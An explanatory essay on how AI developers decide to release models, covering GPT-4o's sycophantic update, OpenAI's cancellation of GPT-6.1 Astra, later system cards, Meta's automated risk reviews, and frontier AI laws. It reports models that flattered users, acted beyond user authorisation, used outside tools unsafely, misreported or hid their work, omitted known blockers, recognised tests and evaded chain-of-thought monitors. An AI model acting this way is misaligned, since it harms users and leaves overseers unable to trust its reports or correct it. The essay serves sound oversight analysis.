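OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

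OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published that Friday, describes how the company checked the update. Staff ran offline evaluations, which need no users, of the model's personality and of skills such as maths and coding. They also ran separate safety evaluations. Experts talked to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who kept the old version.

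OpenAI described only the safety evaluations as able to block a launch. These mostly tested whether a malicious user could get the model to do harm, but also covered its answers to questions about suicide or health. OpenAI also had evaluations for deception and hallucination (made-up facts), but used them more to track progress than to block launches. Nothing in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were working on related problems.

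The A/B test had a different weakness. One of its usual measures is how often users click thumbs up or thumbs down, and OpenAI had partly trained this update on the same kind of click. A model trained that way is likely to score well on that measure, so the good result was weak evidence that the training had gone well. OpenAI had tested the training on clicks and several other changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but it believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy back.

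Some of the expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

Putting the choice that way made the testers justify a delay. The company could instead have asked whether to release a model that experienced testers disliked, based on tests that didn't measure what they disliked. With the same evidence, those who wanted to launch would then have had to justify it. The testers' views also conflicted less with the scores than OpenAI suggested, since none of the tests measured sycophancy.

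In hindsight, the testers' unease looks like a stronger warning than it may have seemed in April. If they had been uneasy about half of all updates and most of those had turned out fine, their unease would have been weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI didn't report how often the testers had raised doubts before.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That is right as long as it doesn't suggest that software made the decision. People at OpenAI could have stopped the release even though it had passed the tests. OpenAI's post-mortem uses "we" throughout and doesn't identify who chose to launch, the same fault Thompson found in the 9/11 Commission's report.

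OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before every launch. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality would now be reasons to block a launch. The company also committed to acting on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when the A/B results looked good, which was unusual because it would let a person's unease outweigh a good score. It said it would add sycophancy tests and, for some launches, an early trial with volunteers.

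### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which it had designated Critical for cybersecurity. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the launch, and OpenAI confirmed the report.

*OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the new model was less lazy than the old one but "didn't quite meet the bar" in two respects. It did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, and it did not report its work accurately enough. According to the Journal's article, quoted in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026), the model would push ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even if that might be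 unsafe. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model reportedly tried to hide what it had and hadn't done.

It isn't clear who made the decision. Jain explained it, but press accounts attribute it to the company. Under OpenAI's Preparedness process, leadership decides after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. That process covers only severe harms, and a model that misreports its work doesn't clearly fall under it. The decision may have gone through the advisory group or the separate approval of model behaviour that OpenAI promised in 2025.

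The available evidence suggests that a judgement, not a fixed threshold, stopped the model. Jain gave no score or pass mark, and "didn't quite" would be an odd way to describe missing one. She compared the model with its predecessor. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations, one on staying within its authority and one on reporting its actions.

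A comparison with the previous model can be a very strict test. GPT-6 Astra had no lapses in the test based on the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI used that test again on its successor, even one lapse would have been a regression, and somebody would have had to decide how many lapses to allow.

The timing shows some willingness on OpenAI's part to give something up. Its developer conference was the next day, and Gangwar thought the company might have announced the model there. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI had released two other models the week before, so it had plenty to sell without GPT-6.1 Astra. Reece suspected that the company had arranged the Journal interview to lower expectations for the conference, but even if it had, it still didn't release the model.

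### What OpenAI released next

OpenAI kept releasing models. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers a different 6.1 model, GPT-6.1 Terra. (A system card is the report on safety tests that accompanies a release.) The addendum has sections on deceiving users and respecting warnings, which are close to the problems that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The next Astra model, GPT-6.2, came out in November with a smaller model called Sol.

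GPT-6.2 Astra had some of the same trouble. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. Both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. The system card has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

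So OpenAI cancelled one model that did worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting its work, and released another that did worse at reporting its work. The decisions may be consistent, since leaving out an obstacle could be a milder fault than giving a false account of what was done, and the cancelled model also exceeded its authority. But OpenAI could also have loosened its standard between September and November. Since it gave no threshold for the first decision, outsiders can't use that decision to check the second.

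A similar score may also be less reassuring than it was in September. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising that it was being tested, which weakens the evidence from any test it passes. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Mowshowitz concludes that an unchanged score means OpenAI is losing ground. That is a reasonable suspicion, though signs of awareness don't prove that the model behaved better because of that awareness. OpenAI reported all these regressions itself.

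### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI has kept part of its 2025 promise. Its system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, included a sycophancy test. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that October, added benchmarks for emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI had consulted more than 170 mental-health experts on an update that, by its own figures, cut unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80 per cent. Deception, which OpenAI had mostly only tracked in April 2025, was one reason a flagship model was stopped 17 months later.

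The harder part of OpenAI's promise was to block a launch on a qualitative signal when the measurements look good. In the closest case, employees using a model trained for long tasks saw failures that the evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused their access. This was the kind of attention the company had promised, but it concerned internal use, where a pause doesn't disappoint customers. GPT-6.1 Astra is not an example, because it did badly on the tests.

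Outsiders therefore don't know whether a tester with only a bad feeling could stop a public launch at OpenAI today. If this has happened, they might never hear of it, since a company has little reason to announce that it delayed a model.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

A month after the GPT-4o episode, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its product risk reviews. Human reviewers had previously considered whether a new feature might invade users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading content, and they had to approve it before release. According to internal documents that NPR obtained, a product team would now fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, which would list the risks and the steps needed to address them. The team would then confirm that it had taken those steps.

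Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complex problems. NPR's documents showed that it was also considering automation in more sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, telling staff that automated controls had reduced the need for manual reviews.

Meta's defence has some merit. A reviewer who must approve hundreds of trivial changes has less attention for the dangerous one, much as a doctor does after hundreds of useless alerts. But the defence depends on somebody knowing beforehand which changes are low-risk. OpenAI had expected its GPT-4o update to be "fairly subtle" and hadn't planned to announce it. Under a system like Meta's, the decision to release it could easily have been left to software.

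The questionnaire is also weaker than the pharmacy's gate, which at least runs the chatbot and checks its replies. Meta's system works only from a description written by the people who want to launch, so it will probably miss any risk they haven't thought of. The new arrangement makes it easier to say who is responsible, because the product team confirms that it has met the requirements. But the team loses the independent reviewer who might have pointed out its mistakes.

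### What the law requires

In Europe and three American states, new laws put duties on companies that develop the most advanced models:

| Law | Main duties | What it mainly regulates |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | The published promise |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | The published promise |
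| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | The published promise, with an outside check |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against these developers since August 2026 | Evaluate models; assess and reduce severe risks | The process |

None of these laws sets a score that a model must reach before release or requires a named person to approve the release. California largely lets developers decide what their frameworks promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, says in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, that companies choose the rules and "the only requirement" is to follow them. This slightly understates the law, which lists subjects that a framework must cover, but a developer can still choose how strict to be on each, and a less strict framework is harder to violate.

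New York came closer to regulating the release decision itself. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor had it amended to follow California's law more closely, and the amendments removed the ban. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

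Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much the audits help will depend on what auditors examine. If they check only whether a company followed its framework, which is the kind of auditing Power criticised, they could approve a framework with a badly chosen threshold.

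The EU goes furthest. Its law requires developers to assess and reduce severe risks regardless of what they have promised. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale, so it can act on what the model does as well as on what its developer wrote. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

All four laws target disasters. OpenAI's framework for complying with the Californian and European rules defines the risks it covers as severe harms, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. A chatbot that encourages thousands of people in their bad decisions, one at a time, would probably not count. OpenAI could have released the GPT-4o update in the same way under any of these laws.

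### The Midas Project's allegation

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 at least three times that year. The allegation is a good test of the law because it concerns whether the company kept a published promise.

The promise is in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May. It names four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It defines three tiers of increasing danger for all of these except manipulation. Forlini reports that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

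OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It pointed to its system cards and its older Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explained how its practices fit the regulations.

This is a fair answer for cyberattacks. The older framework's description of the Critical level is very close to the newer document's description of Tier 3, so anyone comparing the two can work out GPT-6 Astra's missing tier.

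The older framework doesn't assess loss of control as a separate category. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has about 50 pages of evidence on alignment and on how easily people can monitor the model, including tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, but it gives no tier for loss of control.

Choosing a tier would have taken some judgement. A Tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can "reliably evade detection" in a variety of tests. GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. The person responsible for the assessment should have to decide whether "sometimes" amounts to "reliably" and explain the decision. Instead, the public got the evidence without a verdict, and nobody had to defend a conclusion. Nobody had to defend one at the pharmacy either, where the manager had a verdict and never read the evidence.

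Whether OpenAI broke the law is less certain. The framework commits it to reviewing "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. SB 53 also requires a developer to publish summaries of the assessments it carries out under its framework, along with the results. Both points favour the Midas Project. But OpenAI promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", described most of the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory", and never explicitly said it would publish the tier for each model. If OpenAI did assign tiers internally, its main failure was in reporting them; otherwise, it probably skipped a step it had told regulators it would take.

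The missing label may have made little difference to safety. Forlini says each tier carries its own set of safeguards, but in the framework OpenAI promises only "appropriate" safeguards, suited to what the model can do and how the company releases it. So a Tier 2 rating would not have triggered any particular protection.

California's attorney general enforces the law, which carries a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. If the state proved all three violations, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. That is 0.6 per cent of $500 million, the annual revenue above which the law's stricter duties apply, and OpenAI earns far more. Publicity is probably a stronger incentive to comply than the fine.

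Any penalty would fall on a company. OpenAI's framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in Europe, where the Irish company's directors oversee the risks. The framework also requires OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. The pharmacy's log lacked this kind of record. But OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the record in full or to name who approved it.

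### Claims by people who are harmed

The pharmacy would have none of these duties, because it doesn't develop frontier models. Parents whose children received an overdose would have to sue under ordinary liability law. A court would typically ask whether the pharmacy had taken reasonable care. The pharmacy could use the gate's log to show that the version had met a standard set in advance, and the parents could use it to show that the pharmacy already had the ten bad replies when it released the chatbot.
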